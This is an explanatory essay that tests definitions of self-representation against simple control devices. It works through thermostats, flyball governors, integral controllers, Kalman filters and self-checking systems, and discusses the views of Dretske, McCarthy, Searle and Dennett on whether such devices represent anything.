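# Thermostats, Governors and Feedback Controllers as Tests of What Counts as Self-Representation

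## Self-representation, and how a simple device can refute a definition of it

Self-representation is the capacity of a system to represent itself or one of its own states. Philosophers of mind, neuroscientists and roboticists use the notion, and several theories of consciousness rest on it. Definitions of it vary widely, and some require only that a system sense, monitor or correct its own state. A household thermostat seems to meet these looser definitions. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a set point (the temperature it is set to maintain) and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Few people believe that a thermostat represents itself, so philosophers use it, along with other control devices such as the governor that steadies a steam engine, to test proposed definitions. Engineers understand these devices completely, so disagreement about whether one represents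 itself cannot come from ignorance of how it works. The tests raise the question of how regulating a variable differs from representing one's own state.

### Representation, vehicle and content

A state represents something when it stands for that thing and can be right or wrong about it. The position of the needle on a car's fuel gauge stands for the amount of petrol in the tank. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle may point to half full when the tank is empty, and the gauge is then wrong. The needle's position is the vehicle of the representation, which Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The content is what that position represents, in this case that the tank is half full.

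Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, used the same gauge to distinguish what a device represents (the tank) from how the device represents it (as half full or nearly empty). A photograph of a black horse, taken from far off in bad light, may show only a blurry spot. It is still a picture of a black horse, but it does not represent the horse as a horse, let alone as a black one. This distinction matters a good deal for self-representation, because a device could represent itself without representing itself as itself.

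Dretske admitted that his definition of a representational system is undemanding. It covers any system whose function is to indicate, through its states, how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. A tachometer qualifies, and so does a doorbell, which indicates whether someone is pressing the button. He also held that a thermostat must have some means of representing the room temperature as above or below the desired setting, because otherwise we could not explain how it controls the furnace. Other philosophers dispute this, but even if Dretske was right, it follows only that the thermostat represents the room, not that it represents itself.

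### Four senses of "representing one's own state"

Writers on this subject often use one word for very different abilities. *AI Awareness* (2025), for instance, uses "self-awareness" to cover agency, body ownership, self-recognition, the sensing of inner bodily states such as hunger, knowledge of one's own limits, and autobiographical memory. The phrase "representing one's own state" is similarly loose and has at least four senses.

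In the weakest sense of self-representation, which can be called part-to-part representation, one part of a system represents another part. A car with a fuel gauge meets this condition, since the gauge and the tank belong to the same car. Whether a system meets it can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A wall thermostat measures air outside its own casing, but if the system is the whole house, the thermostat monitors one of the system's own states. Many battery-powered thermostats also show a low-battery warning, which represents a state of the thermostat itself by any standard that lets the fuel gauge represent the tank.

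Whole-system representation occurs when a state inside a system stands for the system as a whole. For example, the dot on the chart plotter on a ship's bridge stands for the entire ship and can show it in the wrong place. The plotter represents something larger than the gauge does, but its mechanism can be just as simple. An antenna, a receiver and a display are enough.

In reflexive representation, a state represents itself, so the vehicle and what it represents are the same thing. A sentence can easily do this, as in "This sentence has five words." It is much harder to see how a physical state could represent itself in the way that a gauge represents a tank, because the gauge depends on a causal chain in which the petrol level moves a float and the float moves the needle. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, describes the general difficulty, which is that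 naturalistic accounts of representation require a causal relation between a representation and what it represents, and no state stands in a causal relation to itself. Dretske's definition excludes the reflexive case by its wording alone, since it covers only how things stand with some *other* object.

First-person representation requires that a system represent something as its own. The entry on self-consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with Oedipus. He had heard that the killer of Laius would meet a terrible fate, so he knew something about a man who was himself. But he did not know that he himself would meet that fate, because he did not know that he had killed Laius. When he found out, his behaviour changed. One influential view holds that only thoughts one would express with "I" feed directly into action, and takes this as the mark of first-person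 thought. As a definition, this is circular, because "I" is already a device for knowingly referring to oneself.

One way to avoid the circularity is to start from information that a thinker cannot fail to recognise as being about the thinker, such as the sense of where one's limbs are. A fuel gauge connected to a single tank carries information that can only concern its own car, but nothing in the car recognises this. Without the recognition requirement, a definition that required only that the information be guaranteed to concern the system itself would count the car as representing itself.

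### Why theories of consciousness need the notion

Two families of theories define consciousness partly by self-representation. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when a separate state of the same subject represents it. According to same-order theories, a mental state is conscious when it represents itself or, in some versions, when one part of it represents the whole or another part. Both begin with the claim that a mental state is conscious when one is appropriately aware of oneself as being in it, which Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) call the transitivity principle in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*. On this principle, a pain would not be conscious if its owner were wholly unaware of it. If being aware of something involves representing it, a subject with conscious states must represent some of its own states, and these theories must explain what such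 representation is.

Neither higher-order nor same-order theories of consciousness hold that just any representation of a state makes it conscious. Kriegel gives the standard example of a person who learns in therapy of a repressed emotion. The person now represents the emotion, but it may stay as unconscious as before. Weisberg and Rosenthal consider someone who thinks "I am in a state of metabolizing bilirubin", which ascribes a state of the liver to oneself without making that state conscious. Most formulations therefore require an "appropriate" representation, but the word leaves open which kind is appropriate. Weisberg and Rosenthal require that the awareness seem direct to its subject and ascribe the state to "I, myself", so their theory needs first-person representation. The strictest same-order theories need reflexive representation. Part-to-part representation, as when a car represents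 its fuel, would satisfy neither requirement.

Similar conditions now appear in judgments about artificial systems. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, open with a driver who notices the fuel light, and ask why the driver is aware of it when the car is not. Part of the answer in that line of work is self-monitoring, the capacity to gather information about oneself and use it in one's reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, looked for self-monitoring in Claude, Anthropic's language model, and found "preliminary signatures" of it in the model's internal activity. *Emergence of Self-Awareness in Artificial Systems* (2025) offers a three-part working definition, one part of which is the ability to monitor and reflect on internal states and processes. Without "reflect", a low-battery warning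 would satisfy that part. Dehaene and Naccache's condition is harder to satisfy because the information must enter into reasoning, but how much harder depends on what counts as reasoning.

### The argument by counterexample

Testing a definition of self-representation against a simple device always follows the same form. Suppose a system is defined as representing itself if it measures one of its own variables, compares the result with a set point and acts to reduce the difference.

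1. A theorist proposes that any system that meets this criterion represents itself.
2. A thermostat meets the criterion.
3. A thermostat does not represent itself.
4. Therefore meeting the criterion is not sufficient for self-representation.

The reasoning is valid, and one device is enough to refute the proposal, because the proposal is a claim about every system. *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* (2015) makes a closely related argument about consciousness. It argues that if a theory holds that a mechanism M suffices for consciousness, a computer scientist could build a simple system that has M but is not conscious, so the theory is false. The paper's one worked case comes from the mathematician Scott Aaronson, who showed that a large network of simple logic gates, suitably connected, would score as high as one likes on the measure of consciousness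 in neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory.

The refutation therefore depends on the reasons for believing that a thermostat does not represent itself. Researchers are so confident that a thermostat is not conscious that they use this belief to test their methods. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) estimates the probability that a system is conscious from 37 indicators. Its charitable assessment of a thermostat grants two of them, scaled responses and a form of homeostatic regulation, and gives a probability of 0.000. The paper treats this result as a sign that its framework is sound. That is reasonable, but the result can't then be independent support for the belief, because the paper used the belief to judge the framework. The belief that a thermostat does not represent itself is also less secure than the belief that it is not conscious, since a system might represent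 some of its own states without being conscious.

A sound counterexample must use the same one of the four senses of self-representation as the criterion it targets. Suppose a theorist offers the criterion as an account of part-to-part representation, and a critic replies that a thermostat has no idea of itself as itself. The critic is right, but the reply doesn't refute the criterion, because it concerns first-person representation. It is very plausible that a thermostat lacks first-person representation. It is doubtful that it lacks part-to-part representation, and a thermostat with a battery warning may well have it.

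A defender of the criterion has three replies: deny that the device meets it, accept that the device represents itself, or strengthen the criterion.

The reply that the device does not actually meet the definition is often correct, and people pass over it too quickly. An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is not one of its own variables unless the room counts as part of the system. Loose wording can also make a device seem to meet a definition. A definition may require a system to detect and correct "its own errors", and engineers use the term "control error" for the difference between a variable's measured value and its set point. But a cold room produces a control error even when the thermostat has measured the temperature perfectly, so a control error does not require the device to be wrong about anything.

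It is harder to deny that a device meets a definition of self-representation when its parts match the theory one by one. The 2015 paper describes a hypothetical computer with a camera, a unit that models the surroundings and a second unit that records which state the modelling unit is in. A higher-order theorist can answer that these records are not thoughts. The theorist must then say what a thought is, and a programmer may be able to build something that meets that definition too.

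In his reply to Aaronson, Tononi accepted that if the network has the structure, it is conscious. Such a conclusion is hard to accept about consciousness, since many people would feel bound to give some moral status to whatever they accepted as conscious. The 2015 paper observes that people may grant attention, learning or memory to a simple robot much more readily. Self-representation in its weaker senses probably belongs with these, so accepting that a thermostat represents one of its own states need not be absurd. But the theorist can then no longer use the criterion to pick out anything special about minds.

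In recent work, the most common reply to such counterexamples is to strengthen the definition. *Just aware enough* (2026) denies awareness to a thermostat that cannot adapt its response, generalise across conditions or combine temperature with other information. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes a test of self-monitoring that requires the system to have learned its reference signal. It concedes that a thermostat also works in a closed loop, but people choose the thermostat's set point. That line is already hard to draw for domestic thermostats that learn their schedules from the occupants' habits. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) excludes the ordinary thermostat because replacing it with an equivalent unit would not interrupt any history that the device had accumulated. The paper still grants a minimal form of subjecthood to any bacterium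 or engineered controller that robustly meets its conditions, and it declines to add a complexity threshold just to exclude simple systems. A theory can thus strengthen its criterion and still accept the simple systems that meet it.

It is hard to decide how demanding a criterion of self-representation should be, because a strict one can exclude creatures that most people want to include. Higher-order theories that require concepts of mental states seem to deny consciousness to cats, dogs and infants. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested in response that the higher-order representation could be implicit in how an experience relates to other states and to behaviour. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026), in their revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, point out that any animal that drinks would then implicitly represent its own thirst,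 and that every mental state of every creature might count as conscious.

A thermostat can show that correcting one's own state is not sufficient for self-representation, but such correction may still be necessary. Refuting the claim that it is necessary requires a system that represents itself but regulates nothing. The ship's plotter may be one, if nobody steers by it and no autopilot uses it. Dretske would have answered that such a display represents the ship's position but is not a cognitive state of the ship, because it has no influence on what the ship does.

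## How thermostats, governors and predictive controllers work

The internal states of a control device affect what happens next, whereas a ship's plotter can display the ship's position without anything on board responding to it. Engineers distinguish the controller, which issues commands, from the plant, the process it regulates, such as a heated room or a steam engine. Anything else that acts on the plant, such as the weather or the looms that the engine drives, belongs to the surroundings. One can then ask what each physical state of the device varies with, and whether that quantity belongs to the controller, the plant or the surroundings. This is easy to answer for a thermostat, but harder for controllers that store past errors, predict the results of their own commands and check their own parts.

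### On/off thermostats and two kinds of error

*When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) describes an older type of household thermostat with no digital electronics. Its sensor is a coil with two layers of different metals. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the coil winds or unwinds with the temperature and its free end moves. When the room has cooled enough, the free end touches an electrical contact and the heater comes on. The occupant chooses the set point with a lever that moves the contact. The coil's position varies with the room temperature, which belongs to the plant, while the contact's position is a state of the controller and varies only with the occupant's choice.

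Most thermostats switch at two temperatures, because with only one the heater would switch on and off rapidly. Suppose the set point is 20 °C, and the heater comes on when the reading falls to 19.5 °C and goes off when it rises to 20.5 °C. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature reached last. As long as the heater is strong enough to warm the room, the switch's position therefore shows whether the temperature is rising or falling. Engineers call this dependence on past states hysteresis, and Horsman and colleagues note that it can give a mechanical controller a form of memory.

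If the sensor reads 2 °C too high, the reading falls to 19.5 when the room is at 17.5 and reaches 20.5 when the room is at 18.5. The room therefore cycles around 18 °C, as it would with an accurate thermostat set to 18. The reading still cycles around 20, just as it would if the sensor were accurate and the room were at 20. The textbook chapter *PID Control* derives the same relation for controllers that adjust their output smoothly, where a measurement error affects the controlled variable as a change of set point does, with the opposite sign.

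The control error, the difference between the reading and the set point, never exceeds half a degree here. The estimation error, the difference between the reading and the true temperature, is always 2 °C. The thermostat acts to reduce the control error, and none of its parts vary with the estimation error.

### The flyball governor

Millers used flyball governors in windmills before James Watt adapted the device to the steam engine. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a vertical spindle, which the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, the arms raise a collar, and a linkage from the collar partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the equation for the angle θ between arm and spindle. If the spindle turns at the same speed as the engine, the equation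 reads

θ″ = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here ω is the speed of rotation, l the length of the arm, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction in the mechanism. The first term is the outward pull of the rotation, the second the weight of the ball, and the third slows the arm's movement. θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, and θ″ is the rate at which θ′ changes. Once the arms have settled, both are zero, and what remains is

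cos θ = g/(lω²)

Weisskopf (2019), in *Introduction to the Differential Algebra Normal Form Algorithm using the Centrifugal Governor*, reaches the same formula by balancing the forces on one ball. The mass cancels out, so heavier balls settle at the same angle.

With arms 0.3 m long, the formula gives an angle of about 34° at 60 revolutions per minute and about 47° at 66. A 10 per cent rise in speed moves the arms by 13°, which is enough to work a valve. Below about 55 revolutions per minute the formula has no solution, because a cosine cannot exceed 1, and the arms hang straight down whether the speed is 20 or 50. The angle also lags behind the speed. If the engine jumped from 60 to 66 revolutions per minute, the arms would at first still be at 34°, the angle for the old speed, and would need roughly a second to swing out.

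The formula makes it look as if the arm angle depends only on the engine's speed. But the engine also responds to the valve, and *Bifurcation Analysis of the Watt Governor System* includes a second equation for this:

Iω′ = μ cos θ − F

Here I is the inertia of the engine's flywheel, F is the load and μ expresses how strongly the steam drives the engine at a given arm angle. When the speed has settled, ω′ is zero and cos θ = F/μ, so the load alone determines the settled angle. Combining the two results gives ω² = gμ/(lF), so the settled speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the load. If the engine runs at 66 revolutions per minute and the load increases by 21 per cent, the speed settles at 60 and the arms drop from 47° to 34°.

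The arm angle, a single physical state, therefore varies with both a quantity in the plant, the engine's speed, and a quantity in the surroundings, the load. Speed and load stop corresponding only while the system is adjusting. When a worker connects another loom, the load jumps at once, but the arms do not move until the engine has begun to slow.

Weinberger argues that a governor could not work if it held an engine at a constant speed, as textbooks commonly say it does. The arms both sense the speed and move the valve, so the governor can admit more steam only if the arms drop, and they drop only if the engine runs more slowly. He thinks the governor is better described as matching the supply of steam to the load, and that nothing inside it corresponds to a desired speed. Horsman and colleagues disagree, at least in how they draw the device, because they place the set point in the lengths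 of the linkages, which fix the collar's reference position.

Some algebra supports Weinberger here. He quotes a standard formula in which the steam supply equals k(ωᵣ − ω) + b, where k is a gain, ω is the engine's speed, ωᵣ is the "desired" speed and b is a constant. Suppose k = 2. A governor with a desired speed of 60 and b = 10 then supplies 130 − 2ω, and so does a governor with a desired speed of 65 and b = 0. These are two descriptions of the same machine, so its behaviour cannot determine which speed is the desired one. The linkages fix how much steam flows at each speed, but the engineer who describes the governor chooses which speed to call desired.

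### Controllers that store past errors

The governor is a proportional controller, which means that the size of its correction is proportional to how far the measured variable has moved. A plant with a simpler equation shows what this method can't do. Let x be the amount by which some variable exceeds its set point, so that the controller should keep x at 0, and let

x′ = −x + u + d

where x′ is the rate of change of x, u is the controller's command and d is a constant disturbance from the surroundings. The variable might be the temperature of a cold store and the disturbance the heat that leaks in through the walls. The term −x makes the variable drift back toward the set point when nothing disturbs it. Take d = 1. Without control, x rises to 1 and stays there. With proportional control, u = −4x, the equation becomes x′ = 1 − 5x, and x settles at 0.2.

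Some error must remain, because at x = 0 the command would also be zero and nothing would oppose the disturbance. The general formula in *PID Control* gives an error of d/(1 + K) for this plant, where K is the gain (4 in the example). A gain of 9 would reduce the error to 0.1 and a gain of 99 to 0.01, but no gain removes it. Higher gains also make the system more sensitive to measurement noise, and because real plants take time to respond, a high enough gain usually makes the system unstable.

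Someone could remove the error by hand, by adding a constant of −1 to the command, but would have to change the constant whenever the disturbance changed. Integral action does this automatically, and engineers have also called it "automatic reset". The controller contains a store, z, which grows at a rate proportional to the error, and it subtracts z from its command:

z′ = 4x and u = −4x − z

The system starts where proportional control left it, with x = 0.2 and z = 0. After one unit of time, x has fallen to 0.10 and z has risen to 0.61. After three units, x is 0.01 and z is 0.95. The system can come to rest only at x = 0, because z keeps changing whenever x is not 0. And x can stay at 0 only if z equals the disturbance, which is 1, so z settles at 1.

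No sensor measures d, but a quantity stored in the controller, z, comes to equal it. If the disturbance changed to 1.5, z would also move to 1.5. Control theorists have generalised this result as the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises the principle as the claim that, under certain conditions, perfect regulation requires the controller to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

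Integral action also makes the set point a feature of the device rather than a choice made by whoever describes it. A car's cruise control, which uses integral action, returns to the same speed on a hill as on the flat because its stored value stops changing only at that speed. Weinberger concludes that integral controllers have a set point in a sense that proportional controllers do not.

If one treats the stored value as an estimate of the disturbance, it can be wrong. Suppose the sensor reads 0.5 too high. The integrator drives the reading, and so the control error, to exactly 0. This leaves x at −0.5, and z settles at 1.5, the sum of the disturbance and the sensor's error. Proportional control alone is the worse controller, but it would have shifted x by only 0.4 because it follows the faulty sensor less closely.

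Limits on the controller's strength cause another failure, which engineers call windup. Suppose the cooling unit can push x down with a force of at most 1, just enough to offset a disturbance d of 1. If d rises to 1.5, the unit runs at full power, x climbs toward 0.5, and z keeps growing because the error never disappears. After ten units of time, z is about 19, although d is only 1.5. If the disturbance then vanishes, the unit still runs at full power for another five units of time while z falls, and by the end x is almost one unit too low.

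### Predicting the result of a command

Many industrial controllers add a term that depends on how fast the error is changing. *PID Control* explains this derivative term as a prediction, in which the controller extends the present trend in a straight line and responds to the predicted error. If the error is 3 and falling by 0.5 a minute, a controller that looks two minutes ahead acts as if the error were 2. The prediction may be wrong, for example because someone opens a door in the meantime. But the controller never compares the prediction with what happened, so nothing in it changes when the prediction fails.

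A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements, does make that comparison. Suppose a motor moves a cart along a track, and a filter in the controller estimates the cart's position. The filter stores an estimate of 10 m and a variance, which is the average squared error expected in the estimate. A variance of 1 m² means a typical error of about 1 m. The controller commands the motor to move the cart forward by 2 m and sends a copy of the command to the filter. Neuroscientists call the corresponding signal in animals an efference copy. The filter then updates its estimate in four steps.

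1. It adds the commanded 2 m to the old estimate of 10 and predicts 12. Motors are imprecise, so it adds a variance of 1 for this process noise, and the variance of the prediction is 2.
2. The position sensor reads 13. The mismatch between reading and prediction is 1.
3. The sensor's own noise has a variance of 2. Prediction and reading are therefore equally reliable, and the filter gives the mismatch a weight of 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5.
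4. The new estimate is 12 + 0.5 × 1 = 12.5. The variance falls to (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1.

Without the copy of the command, the filter would have predicted 10, found a mismatch of 3, and estimated 11.5. The copy lets the filter account for the part of the change that the controller caused.

The mismatch can differ from the estimation error. If the cart was really at 12 m, the prediction was right, the sensor caused the whole mismatch, and the correction moved the estimate away from the true position. The controller has no access to the true position, so the mismatch is the only sign of an estimation error that it can use.

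The variance seems to be a new kind of state because it concerns the estimate itself, whereas the estimate varies with the cart's position and the copied command with what the controller has just done. In a standard Kalman filter, the variance depends only on the noise figures that the designer supplied, not on the readings, so the filter does not track its actual reliability, though it may seem to. If the sensor had read 30 instead of 13, the new estimate would have been 21 and the variance would still have been 1. If the sensor's real noise variance were 8 but the designer had entered 2, the average squared error after the update would be 2.5, while the stored variance would remain 1.

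The filter's mismatches contain information that the variance does not. Suppose the motor jams while the controller keeps commanding 2 m at every step. Without random noise, the filter predicts a movement each time, the sensor detects none, and the filter corrects half of the difference. The estimate ends up 2 m ahead of the stationary cart, and the mismatch grows from 2 m to 3 m to 3.5 m and levels off at 4 m, always in the same direction. Noise alone would produce mismatches of about 2 m in either direction, so a program that checked for long runs in one direction would soon detect the fault.

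If the motor works but the sensor starts to read 2 m too far, the estimate again ends up 2 m ahead of the cart. This time the mismatch halves at each step, from 2 m to 1 m to 0.5 m, because the predictions start from an estimate that has absorbed the sensor's error. The same estimation error therefore comes with a large, permanent mismatch in the first case and almost none in the second. As with the thermostat, a constant sensor error leaves no lasting trace inside the device.

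### Controllers that check their own parts

To find a constant error in a sensor, a controller needs a second source of information about the same quantity, such as another thermometer. If one thermometer reads 20 and the other 18, comparing them shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. With three thermometers, the controller can ignore the one that disagrees with the other two, which works unless two fail in the same way.

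A controller can check its sensor against a model of the plant instead of a second thermometer. Suppose a house loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and the outdoor temperature is 0 °C. Holding the house at 20 °C takes 4,000 watts. If the thermostat's sensor reads 2 °C high, the house is held at 18 °C and the heater uses 3,600 watts. A controller that stored the 200-watt figure, measured the outdoor temperature and logged the heater's power could detect that the house was using a tenth less heat than expected and, unlike an ordinary thermostat, raise an alarm about its own sensor.

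The alarm would sometimes be false. If the owner had improved the insulation so that the house lost only 180 watts per degree, holding it at a true 20 °C would also take 3,600 watts. The discrepancy shows that the sensor readings and the model of the house are inconsistent, but the controller needs more evidence to tell which is wrong. Turning the heating off for a night might provide that evidence, since a better-insulated house cools more slowly.

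Horsman and colleagues describe a different kind of check in the guidance computer of the Apollo spacecraft. The computer copied words (short strings of ones and zeros) from storage into working memory, and the copying sometimes corrupted them. A parity check relies on an extra digit in each word, set so that, for example, every intact word has an odd number of ones. If a loaded word has an even number, something has changed it. When a word failed the check, the Apollo computer reset itself to an earlier state. Compared with a thermostat, the computer looks much more like a system that detects an error in itself, because the fault lies in its own memory and it acts on that fault. But the mechanism is very simple. It counts the ones and tests whether the total is odd, so it misses an error that flips two digits in a word.

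Other controllers estimate parameters, the fixed quantities that determine how a system behaves. A wheeled robot can calculate how far it has travelled by counting its wheel turns, but only if its stored figure for the wheels' radius is right. If that figure is 0.10 m, ten turns should carry it 6.28 m. Suppose a laser rangefinder shows it has moved only 5.97 m. The robot can use this mismatch between prediction and measurement to lower the stored radius to 0.095 m. If the tyres have worn, the revision may correct a wrong figure about the robot's own body. Wheel slip could cause the same shortfall, though, and then the revision would introduce an error.

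Industrial controllers often tune themselves, and this can seem similar. In one common method, the controller briefly replaces its usual law with on/off switching, which makes the plant oscillate. It calculates suitable gains from the size and period of the oscillation, then returns to normal operation. If commands that alternate between +1 and −1 make the output swing by 0.1 in each direction, the standard formula gives a critical gain (the gain at which proportional control would oscillate indefinitely) of 4/(π × 0.1), or about 12.7. A widely used rule sets the controller's proportional gain to 0.45 times that figure, about 5.7. The controller has measured the plant and changed itself to suit, but it has not estimated its own gain. The stored number is the gain, so it cannot be wrong in the way the robot's stored radius can, since the wheel has a radius whatever number is in memory.

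The remedy for windup resembles the robot's case. Engineers add a simple model of the actuator, the part that carries out the commands, so the controller can compare its calculated command with the strongest one the actuator can deliver. The controller then drains the integrator in proportion to the difference. In the cold store, with a drain rate of 10, the calculated command would level off at 1.2, just above the limit of 1, and the cooling unit would begin to respond almost as soon as the disturbance ended. The model concerns part of the control equipment and can be inaccurate. If the cooling unit weakened with age so that its real limit was 0.8, the model would still contain the old figure.

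### Where the controller ends

These descriptions all assume a line between controller and plant. In the block diagram in *PID Control*, measurement error enters between the process and the controller and belongs to neither. Horsman and colleagues include the sensor, the set point and the comparison between them in the controller. The thermostat's error of 2 °C therefore belongs to the controller in their diagram but comes from outside it in the textbook's, although the room is equally cold in both cases.

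Physical separability doesn't settle the matter either. If the controller is whatever comes away when someone unscrews the thermostat from the wall, then the thermostat does respond to one of its own states, because its coil bends in response to the coil's own temperature, which follows the air's. Similarly, the governor's arms respond to the rotation of its own spindle, which the engine drives through gears. Any sensor has to be affected before it can indicate anything, so if the change in the sensor counted as one of the system's own variables, every sensing device would track itself.

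The integrator makes the difficulty sharper because its stored value can reflect conditions outside and inside the controller at once. *PID Control* gives a formula in which a constant offset in the controller's command affects the plant exactly as an external disturbance does. Suppose that heat leaking into the cold store contributes 1 and a fault in the controller's output circuit adds 0.3 to every command. The stored value settles at 1.3. The controller does not separate this total into outside and inside parts, and a second controller with a perfect output circuit and a leak of 1.3 would settle at the same value.

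Weinberger faces a related problem in deciding which variables count as inputs from outside a causal system. He suggests that this sometimes depends on the user or the modeller. A cyclist's pedalling turns the wheels, but someone who turns the bicycle upside down can move the pedals by rotating the back wheel. In other cases it depends on the timescale, as when a model of agriculture over a few seasons takes the climate as given.

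The table below draws two boundaries for the devices in this section. The narrow boundary encloses only the controller, while the wide one also includes the plant, as when a whole house or a whole robot is treated as the system. For the Apollo computer, the narrow boundary follows Horsman and colleagues, who treat the parity checker as the controller and the rest of the computer as the plant.

| Internal state | What it varies with | Is that the system's own, if the system is the controller alone? | And if it is controller plus plant? |
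|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the thermostat's coil | Room temperature | No | Yes |
| Settled angle of the governor's arms | Engine speed | No | Yes |
| Settled angle of the governor's arms | Load on the engine | No | No |
| Integrator's stored value | Outside disturbance plus the controller's own offset | In part | In part |
| Kalman filter's position estimate | Position of the cart | No | Yes |
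| Kalman filter's variance | Expected error of the filter's own estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Result of the parity check | Corruption of the loaded word | No | Yes |

Moving the line turns three of the devices, and the parity checker, from systems that track something else into systems that track themselves, without changing their parts. The Kalman filter's variance concerns the filter's own estimate on either line, but the circuits that calculate the variance can be separate from those that calculate the estimate. If someone drew a line between them, one device would be keeping a figure about the accuracy of another. A line like this can be drawn wherever one part of a system tracks a different part.

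## Whether a thermostat or a governor represents anything

Where one draws the line between controller and plant determines whose temperature a thermostat's coil tracks, but tracking a temperature may not be the same as representing it. The width of a puddle tracks recent rainfall, yet few people think a puddle could be wrong about the rain. If the coil is like the puddle, a thermostat represents nothing, including itself, wherever one draws the line. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this for decades. Their arguments about the thermostat have mostly concerned what it takes to have a belief, and their arguments about the governor have mostly concerned whether minds need representations at all.

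### A thermostat with three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. His example turns the heat on a degree below the set temperature and off a degree above it. He ascribed three beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. It also has no introspective beliefs, so it does not believe that it believes the room is too hot.

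McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He did not suppose that a thermostat contains sentences. In a good ascription, he held, the beliefs should be consistent with one another and come from observation or earlier beliefs, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Of two ascriptions that account for the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

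The preference for ascribing fewer beliefs rules out ascribing any to a stone. It also explains why the thermostat has no beliefs about itself. The thermostat would hold the belief "I believe the room is too hot" exactly when it held the belief "The room is too hot", and the extra belief would not change what it does.

McCarthy's own heating system illustrates when ascribing beliefs about itself to a machine would help explain its behavior. The upstairs of his house was too hot because a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. He had wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold, but neither was mistaken. Nothing the system did gave him a reason to say that it knew it had failed. He imagined a better system that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report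 failures and adapt to them. The system's beliefs about its own actions would explain such reports in a way that beliefs about the rooms would not.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle asked what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Real beliefs have content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, and they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. Searle thought the thermostat was not a candidate, and acknowledged that he gave no argument for this. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that denies this is false. He added that if thermostats had beliefs, as McCarthy claimed, minds would be everywhere, and researchers who accepted this could no longer say what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

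McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to telephones and light switches. Searle had quoted a passage about most machines capable of solving problems and applied it to most of the machines in the room. McCarthy argued that for some systems, sometimes including thermostats, ascribing beliefs is the best way to express what someone knows about them. For example, a child who is told that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot will correctly predict that the furnace will go off. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which a number system should include even though nobody needs a number system to deal with a set that has one member.

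Searle's list sets a standard for belief, which is more than representation requires. A fuel gauge can be wrong without being nervous or dogmatic, so a thermostat could fail Searle's test and still represent the temperature. His other point is harder to answer. He suggested that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools serve human purposes, and people extend their own intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about things) to their tools. If so, calling the thermostat "fooled" means that it has stopped doing what its owner wants.

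The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the usefulness of such talk more seriously. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerns systems whose behaviour one can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. He later called this strategy the intentional stance, and in a recollection in Philosophy Now he applied it to a thermostat that "wants" to maintain a temperature and keeps updating its "belief" about the current one. His *True Believers* contrasts the view that having a belief is an objective internal matter, like having a virus, with the view that it is more like having style or talent. Dennett drew on both, holding that it is an objective fact that the stance predicts well, but that only someone who adopts it can see the pattern that makes it work.

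Dennett thought that a thermostat's beliefs had very little content. The same unit would work just as well connected to a refrigerator, without any internal changes, so nothing inside it makes its states about a room or a boiler. Adding more kinds of sensors and more ways of acting would narrow down what its states could be about.

According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, we adopt the intentional stance because it yields the right predictions and no other stance would work as well. The thermostat is a poor case by that test, because a description of the coil, the contact and the heater predicts everything it does. McCarthy himself granted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to understand them. The stance is more useful for the heating controller that finds the house using a tenth less heat than expected and raises an alarm about its own sensor.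 Saying "it suspects its sensor" is a quick and fairly accurate way to predict what that controller will do. But this makes self-representation depend on what helps an observer, and a more patient observer could predict the controller's behaviour without the intentional stance.

### Whose function it is

Dretske wanted an account of representation that did not depend on anyone's predictions. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he separated what a thermostat's metal strip indicates from what it has the function of indicating. How far the strip bends depends on its temperature, so it indicates that temperature, and indication in this sense cannot be wrong. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the strip may reach 25 °C in a room at 18 °C, but it still bends by the right amount for 25 °C. It is in error only if its function is to indicate the temperature of the room.

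The metal strip in a thermostat has a derived function, meaning one it has only because a designer or user gave it that function. The manufacturer connected the strip to a heater because its bending indicates temperature, but someone else could have used the same strip as a bookmark. On Dretske's account, the thermostat does represent the room as too hot, but only because people gave it the job of indicating temperature, just as they gave the fuel gauge its job.

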